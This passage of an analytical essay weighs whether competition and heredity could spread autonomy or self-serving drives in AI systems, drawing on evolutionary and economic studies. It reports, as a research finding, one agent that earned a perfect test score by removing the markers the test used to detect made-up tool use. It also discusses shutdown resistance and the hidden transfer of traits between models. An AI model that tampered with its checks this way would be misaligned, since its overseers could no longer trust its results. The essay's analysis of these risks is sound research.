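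The Lille participants weren't choosing blindly either. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin points out that they avoided settings that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, a later experiment by some of the critics, tests whether people copy blindly and keep whatever works or reason their way toward similar good designs. If they reason, designs can improve without any selection, much as artificial languages become regular in transmission chains.

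In all three cities, people had a clear goal and a way to measure speed, which was enough for steady improvement even when their theories were poor. Similarly, AI engineers can tell that a new model completes more tasks than the last one without knowing what inside it makes the difference, so they can aim at completed tasks and get other traits as well.

### Tweaks, leaps and new combinations

The wheel had only four weights to move, whereas the programming contests run by the software company MathWorks were much more like real engineering. People had a week to write the best program for a hard computing problem, and they could see one another's scores and code and copy the code. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 of these contests in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*. On average, a contest's best solution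 scored 40 times better than its first, although only about 6% of entries beat the leader at the time.

Most contestants stayed close to the current leader. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, half of all entries scored above 0.9 against it. Among entries that took the lead, small changes, or "tweaks", outnumbered radical departures, or "leaps", by 16 to 1. Leaps usually failed, often badly, but a successful leap gained about eleven times as much, on average, as a successful tweak. Multiplying the number of each by its average gain suggests that tweaks supplied very roughly 60% of the progress and leaps the other 40%.

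Competition therefore influenced which variants people produced as well as which ones succeeded. People used the scores to decide where to look, and as they converged on the leader, the variety of code in circulation fell. If AI developers behave the same way, they will soon build many agents similar to a successful one, and few will work on different designs, including some that might have turned out better. Miu and colleagues warn that the contests didn't necessarily end with the best possible solution.

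In *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) found that most of the progress came from contestants who were willing to invent or imitate as the situation required.

A contest also has a fixed scoring rule, so entrants, unlike inventors elsewhere, can't succeed by finding a new use for the program. Erwin (2017), in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, makes the related complaint that evolutionary biologists often describe change as a search through existing possibilities and so leave out how new ones arise.

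Many new possibilities in technology come from combining things people already have. The economist W. Brian Arthur, who defines a technology as a means to a human purpose, made this the centre of his theory of invention. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) looked for this pattern in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Examiners give each patent one or more codes, from a list of about 161,000, for the technologies that make it new. Of all the patents, 77% have at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by the end of the period. Roughly 60% of new patents introduce a combination that no earlier patent had, and the rest refine an existing one. New codes have become much rarer since about 1870.

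These codes reflect examiners' judgements and leave out unpatented inventions. We also can't tell from them whether an inventor had a goal. But trying combinations at random would be a hopeless way to search so large a space, since 161,000 codes make almost 13 billion pairs, before counting larger combinations. Youn and colleagues remark that nobody combines technologies to make an espresso-making toothbrush. Inventors rule out most combinations without trying them, which isn't possible when genes are shuffled.

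Kell and Lurie-Luke (2015), in *The virtue of innovation*, liken incremental innovation to mutation and disruptive innovation to recombination. The contest entries don't fit this division neatly. Successful tweaks contained code from an average of 64 original sources, compared with 36 for successful leaps, because anyone who copied the leader also copied everything the leader had borrowed.

AI agents are combinations too. Developers gave question-answering language models the means to run programs, use a browser, and repeatedly act and check the result. A company that wants more delegated autonomy in its product can add the missing parts in one release, without waiting for a long series of lucky accidents.

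Recombination can also spread traits that nobody was thinking about. Siyari, Dilkina and Dovrolis (2018), in *Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems*, simulated systems made of reusable parts. When they strongly favoured new designs that were easy to build from the existing parts, a few complex parts ended up in almost every design. Large language models are reused in a similar way in today's software, so a quirk that arises in one can turn up in hundreds of products.

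### Which steps of AI training are aimed

A developer first chooses an objective, training data and a network design. These choices are deliberate, though the developer may not foresee all their effects. The network's initial weights are random, so they are not chosen to serve the objective.

Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the error on the current examples. Its steps therefore tend to be improvements, unlike mutations. But the calculation covers only the objective and very small changes to the weights, so it gives no information about how the finished model will behave in situations the objective doesn't measure.

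Reinforcement learning involves more trial and error. The model makes many partly random attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The attempts are partly blind, but somebody decided what the scoring rewards.

So a step can be aimed at one trait and blind to another. Suppose developers reward a model for finishing a day's programming without help. They are aiming at delegated autonomy, and in effect at goal-directedness too, because something will go wrong during the day and the model will have to find another way to finish. They aren't aiming at resistance to being switched off, so the variation is blind to that trait, and if it appears it will be a by-product.

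This difference matters for the two conclusions that people draw from selection arguments. Developers' intentions can explain why autonomous, goal-directed systems arise, but not self-serving drives in the same way, because hardly anyone wants to build systems that have them. The traditional picture of undirected variation fits these drives better, and the question becomes which accidental variants survive.

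### Faster search, and the wrong target

AI systems now create some of the variants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, agents modify their own code, evaluate the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. In September 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work in parallel on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. They had a solution in about 88 hours and spent 17 more writing it in a form a computer could check.

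Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use both examples to introduce a model of how much faster such a search is than natural selection. In the model, every individual bets on one of two outcomes in each generation. The outcome is the same for everyone, and those who bet wrongly leave no offspring, so a lineage whose members all made the same bet would sooner or later die out. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members who bet on each outcome matches that outcome's probability. Suppose the first outcome has probability p, and a share f of the lineage bets on it. The growth that the lineage loses in each generation, which Lo and Zhao call its regret, is:

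R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is zero when f equals p and rises as they move apart.

Then the environment changes. In the main example p goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already bets on the first outcome 60% of the time. The population can adapt in three ways:

- **Darwinian:** No lineage changes its behaviour. The well-adapted one outgrows the other by about 8% per generation until it takes over.
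- **Lamarckian:** Selection continues, but members of the badly adapted lineage also learn and pass on what they have learned. Each generation closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, here 10%.
- **Agent-directed:** Before this learning takes place, an agent generates one or more variants of its behaviour. Each closes a random part of the gap, here up to half of it. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the new optimum, and learning starts from there.

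Lo and Zhao simulated each case 200,000 times. The average number of generations that the population needed was:

| Regret left, as a share of the initial level | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

In the Darwinian population, most of the time passes before a rare lineage becomes common. If no one had the right behaviour at the start, it would never appear, because the model has no mutation. Learners don't depend on a rare lineage spreading, since they can improve the behaviour they already have.

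Search always makes adaptation faster than learning alone. Learning beats selection in the long run only if λ > 1 − e^(−Δ), where λ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes in each generation and Δ is the well-adapted lineage's initial advantage in log growth. In the example, Δ is 0.081, so λ has to exceed about 7.8%. Slower learning can still beat selection over a shorter period. If λ were 5%, the model's formulas imply that learning would cut regret to 1% of its initial level in about 46 generations, compared with 145 for selection alone.

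Part of this ranking follows from the assumption that learning and search always move toward the new optimum. Real engineers often move away from it. The agent also directs little, because it decides only how many variants to generate. The figures show how powerful well-aimed variation could be, but they aren't an estimate of how quickly real AI systems will change.

A further result is more relevant to AI because it drops the assumption that the evaluator's aim is right. If the evaluator favours betting on the first outcome 50% of the time, when 60% would be best, the agent's behaviour approaches 50% exactly as fast as it would have approached 60%, and its scores keep improving. True regret falls from 0.081 to 0.020 and stays there, and generating more variants only gets the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner.

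One descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error, because the number of offspring depends on what really happens and not on the evaluator's assessment. With a target of 50%, the lineage that bets correctly has an advantage of only about 2% per generation, so it would need roughly 460 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Smaller errors last longer because they reduce the number of offspring less. With a target of 55%, the correction would take about 1,800 generations. Selection can correct the error only if some lineage still has the right behaviour, so it can't do so if every lineage follows the same faulty evaluator.

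### Why designers might aim at autonomy

The average autonomy of AI systems could rise in two ways. Developers might release systems with widely varying degrees of autonomy and customers might abandon the less autonomous ones, in which case buyers do most of the selecting. Or every developer might conclude early on that customers will want agents and stop working on anything else. Most of the change would then come from redesign, and buyers would never have much of a choice. The programming contests suggest that something closer to the second case is common once people can see what is winning.

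Competition may still explain both histories, since developers may aim at autonomy because they expect demand for it. But in the second history, competition spreads autonomy only by changing what developers intend. The selection argument originally claimed that competition will spread autonomy whatever developers intend, so a defender who gives this reply gives up part of that claim.

Expected demand can also differ from actual demand. A developer's forecast is a target much like the evaluator's in Lo and Zhao's model, and thousands of engineers can work very efficiently toward a mistaken target. Developers will see the mistake in sales figures only if some company still sells good tool AI. If every large developer had forecast that buyers would want agents, agents would dominate the market even if many buyers would have preferred a tool.

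## What is passed on when one AI system descends from another

Competition can build up a trait over many generations only if each new system keeps most of what the last one had. The selection argument's first premise therefore requires new AI systems to resemble old ones in autonomy, goal-directedness or self-serving drives specifically, not just in general. These traits may not be passed on in the same way.

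### Heredity without genes

A technology can inherit features in several ways. A factory can build a second machine from the same drawings, and a server can copy a file. A rival can imitate a finished product without seeing its drawings. Engineers can put last year's engine into this year's car, and an industry can build to one published design, as the makers of plugs and sockets do.

A copied file keeps every feature, including unnoticed faults, whereas an imitator reproduces only what seems worth having, so hidden faults tend to disappear. Hardly anyone would deliberately imitate a self-serving drive, so it would have to spread mainly by copying or by the reuse of parts.

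Debates about applying Darwin to culture have mostly concerned memes, supposed units of culture that replicate as genes do. Gray, Greenhill and Ross argue that descent with modification doesn't require memes. They recommend studying culture with the methods biologists use to reconstruct family trees.

Old manuscripts show how such methods work. If a scribe skips a line, copies made from that manuscript will lack it too, so two manuscripts with the same gap probably share an ancestor. *Phylomemetics* (Howe and Windram, 2011) reports that scribal copying is so similar to the copying of genes that researchers can run biologists' tree-building software directly on the texts.

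### Where the trees tangle

Manufactured goods are harder to arrange in a family tree. Niles Eldredge, a palaeontologist, tried to draw one for cornets, the trumpet-like brass instruments he collects. *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, describes the attempt. His first tree, which covered 36 instruments and used 17 features, looked more like a bush, because makers had taken ideas from one another and the same innovations turned up in many lines.

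Around 1855, for example, the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player a better grip. British makers adopted the change almost at once. Makers also added it to cheaper models from an older line, which still had an earlier kind of valve. When features pass between contemporary lineages like this, instead of from parent to offspring, it is called horizontal transmission.

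In 2007 Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets instead. They built one tree by grouping the most similar instruments, then searched for the trees that explained the features with the fewest changes. Another program proposed links between branches, which they drew on the first tree. They kept a link only if at least one feature in one of the fewest-changes trees supported it. The blog post's author doubts that anyone else could repeat the procedure, so the network is better evidence that cornet makers borrowed than of how much they borrowed.

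Programming languages leave fuller records. In *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, Valverde and Solé (2014) took Wikipedia's information about which languages had influenced which and simplified it with a similarity measure like those online shops use to recommend products. They found that new languages appeared in bursts, when designers recombined components of earlier languages to suit new technical and social niches, and that exchange between lines was widespread.

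Crafa (2015), in *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, suspects that the lineages are even more tangled than this picture suggests. Linguists get fairly clean trees of human languages partly because they compare about 200 basic words, such as "mother" and "sun", that people seldom borrow. Crafa thinks a similar list for programming languages would be controversial at best. It is also unclear what counts as a species. A computer rejects a program that mixes Java with C++, but someone designing a new language can easily borrow features from both.

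Some borrowing between lineages does not badly distort a reconstructed evolutionary tree. *Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?* simulated languages that borrowed words at realistic rates, and the reconstructed trees still had roughly the right shape, though the estimated dates were less reliable. But technologies may not change in the same way as vocabularies. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution* studied the looms and languages of Kra-Dai speakers and found that the looms changed in bursts while the basic vocabulary changed gradually.

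*Dominant Design Prediction with Phylogenetic Networks* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2024) traces the descent of Chinese mobile phones with a network instead of a tree. The network links every phone to every phone of the year before. A tree would link each phone only to the earlier phone it most resembles, but phones also take important features from predecessors they hardly resemble. Features that eventually appeared in more than half of new phones took about three years, on average, to reach that share.

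### What borrowing does to adaptation

Borrowing lets one product combine useful features that arose in rival lines, so neither line has to invent both. It also weakens competition between the lines, because once rivals copy an advantage, it stops winning customers for the line that had it first.

In the Price equation example, three AI products had autonomy scores of 2, 5 and 8, and customers' choices alone raised the average by 0.64. If the makers of the two less autonomous products also imitate the leader and close half the gap, their successors score 5 and 6.5. Customers' choices and imitation together then raise the average from 5 to about 6.82, with imitation accounting for 1.18 of the rise. The gap between the most and least autonomous products also shrinks from 6 to 3, so customers have less to choose between in the next round. Autonomy increases faster than it would without imitation,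 but a smaller share of the increase comes from some products outcompeting others.

Borrowing can also separate features that work only together. A company might copy a rival's agent, including its ability to spend money, but not the checks that kept its spending under control.

Bacteria show that adaptations can build up even when traits pass between unrelated lineages. They pass genes to unrelated neighbours, so a gene for resisting an antibiotic can enter a species that never evolved one. The cell then copies that gene at each division, like its other genes, and wherever doctors use the antibiotic, cells with the gene outgrow cells without it. Selection therefore works on borrowed genes as it does on inherited ones. *Networks of lexical borrowing and lateral gene transfer* takes a similar view of language, treating borrowed words as a source of variation that belongs in a language's history.

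Bacteria can take genes from one another and still build on earlier improvements because they copy their genes accurately between transfers. A fashionable feature that every company copied one year and dropped the next would spread as widely as one they kept, but later improvements could not build on it.

### Family trees of AI models

Developers publish AI models on Hugging Face for others to use, and many entries name the model that the new one came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models. Developers often make a new model, or "child", by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, although only two of its eighteen children had children of their own.

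Laufer and colleagues measured relatedness by comparing the models' descriptions, not their weights or behaviour. They treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They counted the terms in the metadata, gave more weight to rare ones, and calculated how closely two models' terms matched.

Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, because one round of changes separates a child from its parent and two rounds separate it from its sibling. The result makes sense if developers tend to make the same changes. If a parent model handles forty languages and two developers each adapt it for English only, the children will resemble each other more than either resembles the parent.

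The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of pairs, and the task differed in 23%. Licences shifted from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms, and languages shifted towards English. A child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's.

These changes belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, so models could drift towards English because most developers want it, even if English-only models don't have more offspring than others. Some of the siblings' resemblance may also come from shared software that fills in the descriptions, since about 30% of derived models had documentation that mentioned automatic generation. The comparison leaves out models merged from two or more parents, and it can't include descent that nobody recorded. It also doesn't measure autonomy. Researchers could use the same family trees to test whether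 selection favours autonomous models, but they would have to score each model's autonomy and count its offspring.

Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, doubts that modern AI has heritable variation unless it is added deliberately, because training pushes models with the same objective towards the same solution. Kruijssen therefore altered models' coefficients at random. In simple prediction tasks that changed without warning, the best model after the task changed was one of the altered ones about 80% of the time. Kruijssen's doubt is compatible with the variety on Hugging Face if most of that variety lies between models for different jobs. Models that compete for the same job, which are the ones a market can select among, may differ much less.

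### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

A child can also inherit traits that its description doesn't mention and its developer didn't want. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a "student" on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

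Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*: if a teacher and student start with the same weights, training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move it towards the teacher in general. In the original experiments, the effect did not appear when the teacher and student had different base models.

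Tang and colleagues tested how much a teacher and student model must share for the teacher's preference to pass to the student. They used small language models that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They checked whether each student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every comparable student whose teacher had no such preference. For students that did, they measured how much the probability of naming the animal rose.

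| What teacher and student share | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the smallest of these effects was too frequent to be chance, so transmission doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. With larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a dog-loving OLMo teacher chose dogs 5% of the time, compared with 10% before training.

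Abilities can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a model to count letters, then fine-tuned a student model on the first model's answers to unrelated instructions. In the more successful of two versions of the experiment, the student's counting accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to about 60%. A student from a different model family stayed below 10%, as before.

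Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Many of the experiments use LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer peaked at an intermediate add-on size and vanished when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions it had seen in training, and in 13% without them. An untrained model mentioned wolves in 9%.

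Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a learning rate tuned for each size and got a different curve. The smallest add-on gave the strongest transfer. With it, the student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights. Training all the weights also worked once they used far more data, so the effect doesn't depend on add-ons, although it's weak in some ordinary kinds of training.

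A preference for cats is very different from resistance to being switched off. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the concept of owls is also active in a teacher model that prefers owls, so these experiments can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. The results suggest that unwanted traits could persist in a family of models that share a base and are repeatedly fine-tuned on one another's outputs. A developer that trains its next model from new random weights would interrupt most of this inheritance, even if it used the old model's outputs as data.

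### What carries autonomy

Autonomy doesn't have to be in the weights. A company that replaces its AI model with one from another supplier may keep most of what made the old system autonomous:

| Possible carrier | How a later system gets it | What happens when the company changes supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copying or fine-tuning | The company loses the old ones |
| Training methods | Engineers reuse tasks, data and scoring rules | The new supplier's methods replace the old supplier's |
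| Surrounding software | Reuse of code, or imitation | Most of it can stay |
| Access permissions | Administrators carry over the settings | They stay until someone revises them |
| Company routines | Staff teach new staff, and rivals imitate | They change slowly, if at all |

Suppose twenty online shops use identical copies of one model to handle refund requests. In ten of them, the model is an adviser that recommends a refund or a refusal, and a clerk decides. In the other ten, it's an agent. A program feeds it each request, it can pay out up to $200 without approval, and staff check a sample of its decisions once a week. During the next year, no shop opens, closes or grows, but five of the first ten copy the agent set-up.

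If an agent scores 1 for autonomy and an adviser scores 0, the average has risen from 0.50 to 0.75. How much of the rise counts as selection depends on the unit of selection, the thing whose differing success is being counted:

| Unit | What happened | Change due to selection | Change due to transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, scored on its weights | Every copy stayed the same | 0 | 0 |
| Shop | All twenty survived, and five changed their methods | 0 | +0.25 |
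| Set-up (software, permissions and routine together) | Agent set-ups went from 10 to 15, and adviser set-ups from 10 to 5 | +0.25 | 0 |

All three counts are correct, but they aren't equally useful for forecasting. Counting models shows no change, so it misses the spread of autonomy. Someone who counts set-ups will expect autonomy to survive the arrival of a new model, but will also see that it could disappear in an afternoon if the shops withdrew the permission to pay after a costly fraud, which they could do without changing the weights.

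Goal-directedness depends more on the model. If the payment system rejects a refund, software can prompt the model to try again, but the ability to find another way to pay comes largely from training. A self-serving drive would probably also have to be in the weights, or at least somewhere that influences the model's choices. In the shops, autonomy spread without one set of weights gaining share over another, so the year's competition did not select for such a drive.

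This could change if developers noticed the demand for agents and trained their next models to work well in agent set-ups. The set-ups would then influence which models succeed, much as a habitat influences which animals survive. Models could inherit goal-directedness through the training methods, even if each new model started from random weights.

### How much similarity is enough

Hendrycks is right that some similarity between generations is enough for evolution in the minimal sense, but a slight resemblance has very limited effects.

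Suppose that designers who started afresh would give every product an autonomy score of 5, and that selection raises the average by 0.64 in each round. Each successor keeps only a fraction h of its predecessor's distance from 5. If D is the average distance above 5, then:

next D = h × (D + 0.64)

D stops rising when it reaches 0.64h ÷ (1 − h). If successors keep 10% of the difference, the average never rises more than 0.07 above 5, however long competition lasts. If they keep half, the limit is 0.64, and if they keep 90%, it's 5.76. The average can rise without limit only if successors keep the whole difference. The calculation assumes that new variation keeps selection equally strong in every round, which favors the selection argument.

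Adaptations with many parts need even more accurate copying. If a design depends on twenty features and a successor has a 90% chance of keeping each one, only 12% of successors will keep them all. If the chance is 99%, 82% will.

Engineers can compensate for poor copying. They can test whether a new model has lost an ability, then retrain it or return to the old weights. They can also revive old designs, as modern makers have done with the deeply curved cornet, which dominated the late nineteenth century and nearly disappeared around 1900. But engineers restore only what they want and can recognise. If a new agent starts asking permission for everything, customers will complain and the developer will fix it, so autonomy can accumulate even when little else passes from one model to the next.

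Nobody would restore a self-serving drive that disappeared in a new model. The drive would have to survive through the copying of weights or training data, and developers would try to remove it if they found it. Gradual evolution of such drives therefore needs much more faithful heredity than the spread of autonomy does. However, if developers reuse a training method that tends to produce a drive, the drive can reappear in every generation without passing from model to model. Later systems would then inherit the training method, and changing it could remove the drive from all of them.

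### Reproduction as a composite

Companies' routines are hard to inherit because they depend on the habits of particular people. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey suggests that AI could change this, and that people and AI might one day reproduce as a single unit.

In biology, organisms that once reproduced separately have combined into one. The cells of animals and plants, for example, descend from a partnership between two kinds of microbe. According to Rainey, such a composite becomes an evolutionary individual when it has offspring that resemble it as a whole, because selection can then work on whole composites. He considers three routes by which people and AI might together become such an individual.

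In the first route, AI remains what he thinks it broadly is now, a system with "persistence without descent". Developers retrain it and keep the improvements, but it doesn't reproduce independently. It could alter the conditions in which people live and have children, but the combination of people and AI would have no offspring. This fits a large company's continually updated service better than the branching model families on Hugging Face. In the second route, AI systems that replicate on their own form partnerships with people, as in a symbiosis. In the third, every child receives an AI system derived from the ones their parents used, so the person and the AI pass on their traits together.

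Rainey also applies the idea to business, where the process would take fewer steps. If a company's routines, accumulated knowledge and ways of making decisions were in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and hire new people around it, creating a descendant company that resembled its parent. Market competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produced others like themselves, and companies would tend to hire, train and keep people who complied with the AI's routines.

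Restaurant chains already pass on routines through manuals and training courses, but a manual leaves much to the manager's judgement. An AI system might carry much of that judgement too. This would make the inheritance of routines more faithful and give firms true offspring, which they mostly lack today.

The founder of such a partnership may not stay in charge of it. Rainey compares people's possible future to what happened to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. They descend from free-living bacteria, but they have lost most of their genes and now work under the control of the cell's nucleus. He describes the analysis as speculative, and the business version depends on AI systems that can carry nearly everything that makes one company differ from another. The AI wouldn't have to want to reproduce, because a company's owners could do all the copying for profit. The owners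 could also stop opening branches.

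## How strongly markets select among technologies

Even if businesses could copy each other's methods without error, competition would spread the better methods only as fast as it moved customers and money to the firms that used them. Selection arguments about AI usually assume that customers and money move quickly. Economists have debated that assumption since 1950 and have more recently measured how well it holds.

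### Success without foresight

Economic theory commonly assumes that firms choose the most profitable option. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that a firm facing an uncertain future can't know which option that is. He argued that economists could still predict which firms would do well, because competition removes the ones that lose money.

Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago by car on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and their drivers look as if they had planned the trip. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing what anyone was thinking. Alchian reasoned in the same way that even if no employer reacts to a rise in wages, firms that already use fewer workers per machine will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving,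 so the average firm will come to rely less on labour.

The argument for agentic AI has the same structure. If autonomy makes firms cheaper to run, firms that happen to use autonomous systems will survive more often, and autonomy will spread even if no manager chose it to lower costs.

Alchian recognized limits to what this could prove. To survive, a firm needs only to make a profit, which means doing better than its actual rivals, even if they all perform poorly. The market also can't select a design that nobody has offered. Success may also be luck, which Alchian illustrated with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long life is therefore poor evidence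 of merit unless we know how many similar firms started out with it.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains a bolder claim that Milton Friedman made in 1953. He thought natural selection helped to justify the assumption that firms maximise profits. On this view, managers' intentions hardly matter, because firms that don't maximise profits run short of capital.

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, had already attacked this way of thinking in 1952. Her main complaint, according to Levallois in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, was that biological analogies leave out human motives and decisions. She also thought they made the growth of big business seem natural and even inevitable, and so drew attention away from public policy. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who compared a large company to a prize rose that a gardener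 can grow only by sacrificing the buds around it.

Penrose also objected that if economists can work out what a firm must do to survive, managers can presumably work it out too and do it on purpose. Garcia Gojon (2023), in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, takes a position close to hers and concludes that a realistic theory must start from entrepreneurs who seek profit by judgement and calculation. AI developers, who may build agents because they expect demand for them, fit this description better than the travellers.

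### Firms that keep their habits

In the 1960s the economist Sidney Winter pointed out that Friedman's argument also depended on something like heredity. A firm that happens to adopt a good policy this year will gain from it next year only if it keeps the policy. Unlike Alchian's travellers, who stay on their roads, a firm can change its policy at any time. Profit will also make the firm bigger only if the owners reinvest it.

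Winter and Richard Nelson built these requirements into *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the founding text of modern evolutionary economics. Firms in the book follow routines, which are established ways of setting prices, running machines and deciding how much to spend on research. A firm inherits its routines from its past. If the routines are profitable, the firm expands. If they aren't, it shrinks or looks for better ones through research or by copying a rival.

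In one version of the theory, where prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, firms that maximise profits grow fastest and take over the market, as Friedman expected. Blume and Easley show that this result depends on the fixed prices. When efficient firms expand, they change the prices of what they buy and sell, and at the new prices a different kind of firm may earn more. Efficient firms can even lose out to inefficient ones. Something similar could happen in AI if the developers of very large models bought so many chips that the price rose and smaller models became more profitable.

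The firms that survive are also not always the ones that earn the most on average. Blume and Easley cite a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which owners decide how much profit to take out of the company. Owners who maximize the value of their dividends never leave more than a certain amount in the company, so a long enough run of bad years will ruin it. A company that keeps more cash lasts longer but is worth less to its owners.

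### The replicator equation

The strength of selection needs a definition before anyone can measure it. Many evolutionary models of industry use the replicator equation, in which a firm or design gains market share if it is better than average and loses share if it is worse. A simple form is:

ds/dt = A × s × (π − π̄)

Here s is the design's share of the market, π is its competitiveness and π̄ is the average competitiveness of all designs, weighted by their shares. For easy arithmetic, competitiveness can be measured as the yearly growth rate a design would have if buyers responded fully to its merits. A is the strength of selection, which is 1 if buyers respond fully and 0 if they ignore the differences. The designs never change, so the equation covers only the selection term of the Price equation.

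Suppose a new design has 10% of the market, its one rival has the other 90%, and the new design has a 10% yearly advantage. The ratio of their shares has to rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a ninefold increase. The time this takes is ln 9 ÷ (0.10 × A), or about 22 ÷ A years:

| Strength of selection | Share after one year | Share after five years | Time to reach half the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 10.9% | 15.5% | 22 years |
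| A = 0.5 | 10.5% | 12.5% | 44 years |
| A = 0.1 | 10.1% | 10.5% | 220 years |

The better design wins in every row, but 220 years is too long for the prediction to be useful, because engineers would have replaced both designs many times by then. A general trait such as autonomy could outlast any one design, but only if engineers kept building it into the replacements.

### What the measurements show

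Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, looked for this kind of selection in the accounts of 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries, from the early 2000s to 2007. They split each industry's productivity growth into two parts:

ΔΠ = Σ s̄Δπ + Σ π̄Δs

In this formula π is a firm's output per worker, s is its share of the industry's employment, and a bar means the average of two successive years. The first sum is the growth from firms' own improvement. The second is the growth from more productive firms gaining share, which economists usually treat as a measure of market selection. Godfrey-Smith showed that two versions of the Price equation give different accounts of changes that involve both effects. Dosi and colleagues split those changes equally between the two sums.

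They then asked how much of the variation in firms' sales growth productivity could account for. The figures below are medians across industries:

| Country | Productivity growth due to shifts in share | Variation in sales growth that productivity accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 9% | 15% |

Most of the improvement therefore happened inside firms. In the typical German industry, workers moved slightly towards the less productive firms. Selection was no stronger in Britain and America, despite their reputation for freer markets, and no group of industries had strong selection in all four countries. Shifts in share supplied 57% of productivity growth in French textiles, for example, but contributed negatively in the other three countries' textile industries.

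The sales figures are harder to reconcile with the replicator equation. According to the equation, a firm that is better than its rivals should keep gaining share for as long as it stays better. But almost all the link between productivity and growth came from recent changes in productivity, and firms that had been ahead for years gained hardly any extra growth from their lead. The differences between firms were also large. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it, and both were still in business.

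In an earlier study of French and Italian industry, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2009) found an even weaker link, with productivity accounting for only 3–5% of the variation in growth. They concluded that firms have a good deal of freedom in how they behave. The figure was low partly because their method left out each firm's average productivity over the whole period.

These studies may miss some selection. Dosi and colleagues couldn't tell a firm that had closed from one whose accounts were missing, so their figures cover only firms that stayed in business. About half of new firms close within five years, and researchers disagree about how much this turnover adds to productivity. The period studied is also short. But Dosi and colleagues argue that the most likely errors in their analysis of sales would exaggerate the effect of productivity, so those errors are unlikely to explain the weak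 result.

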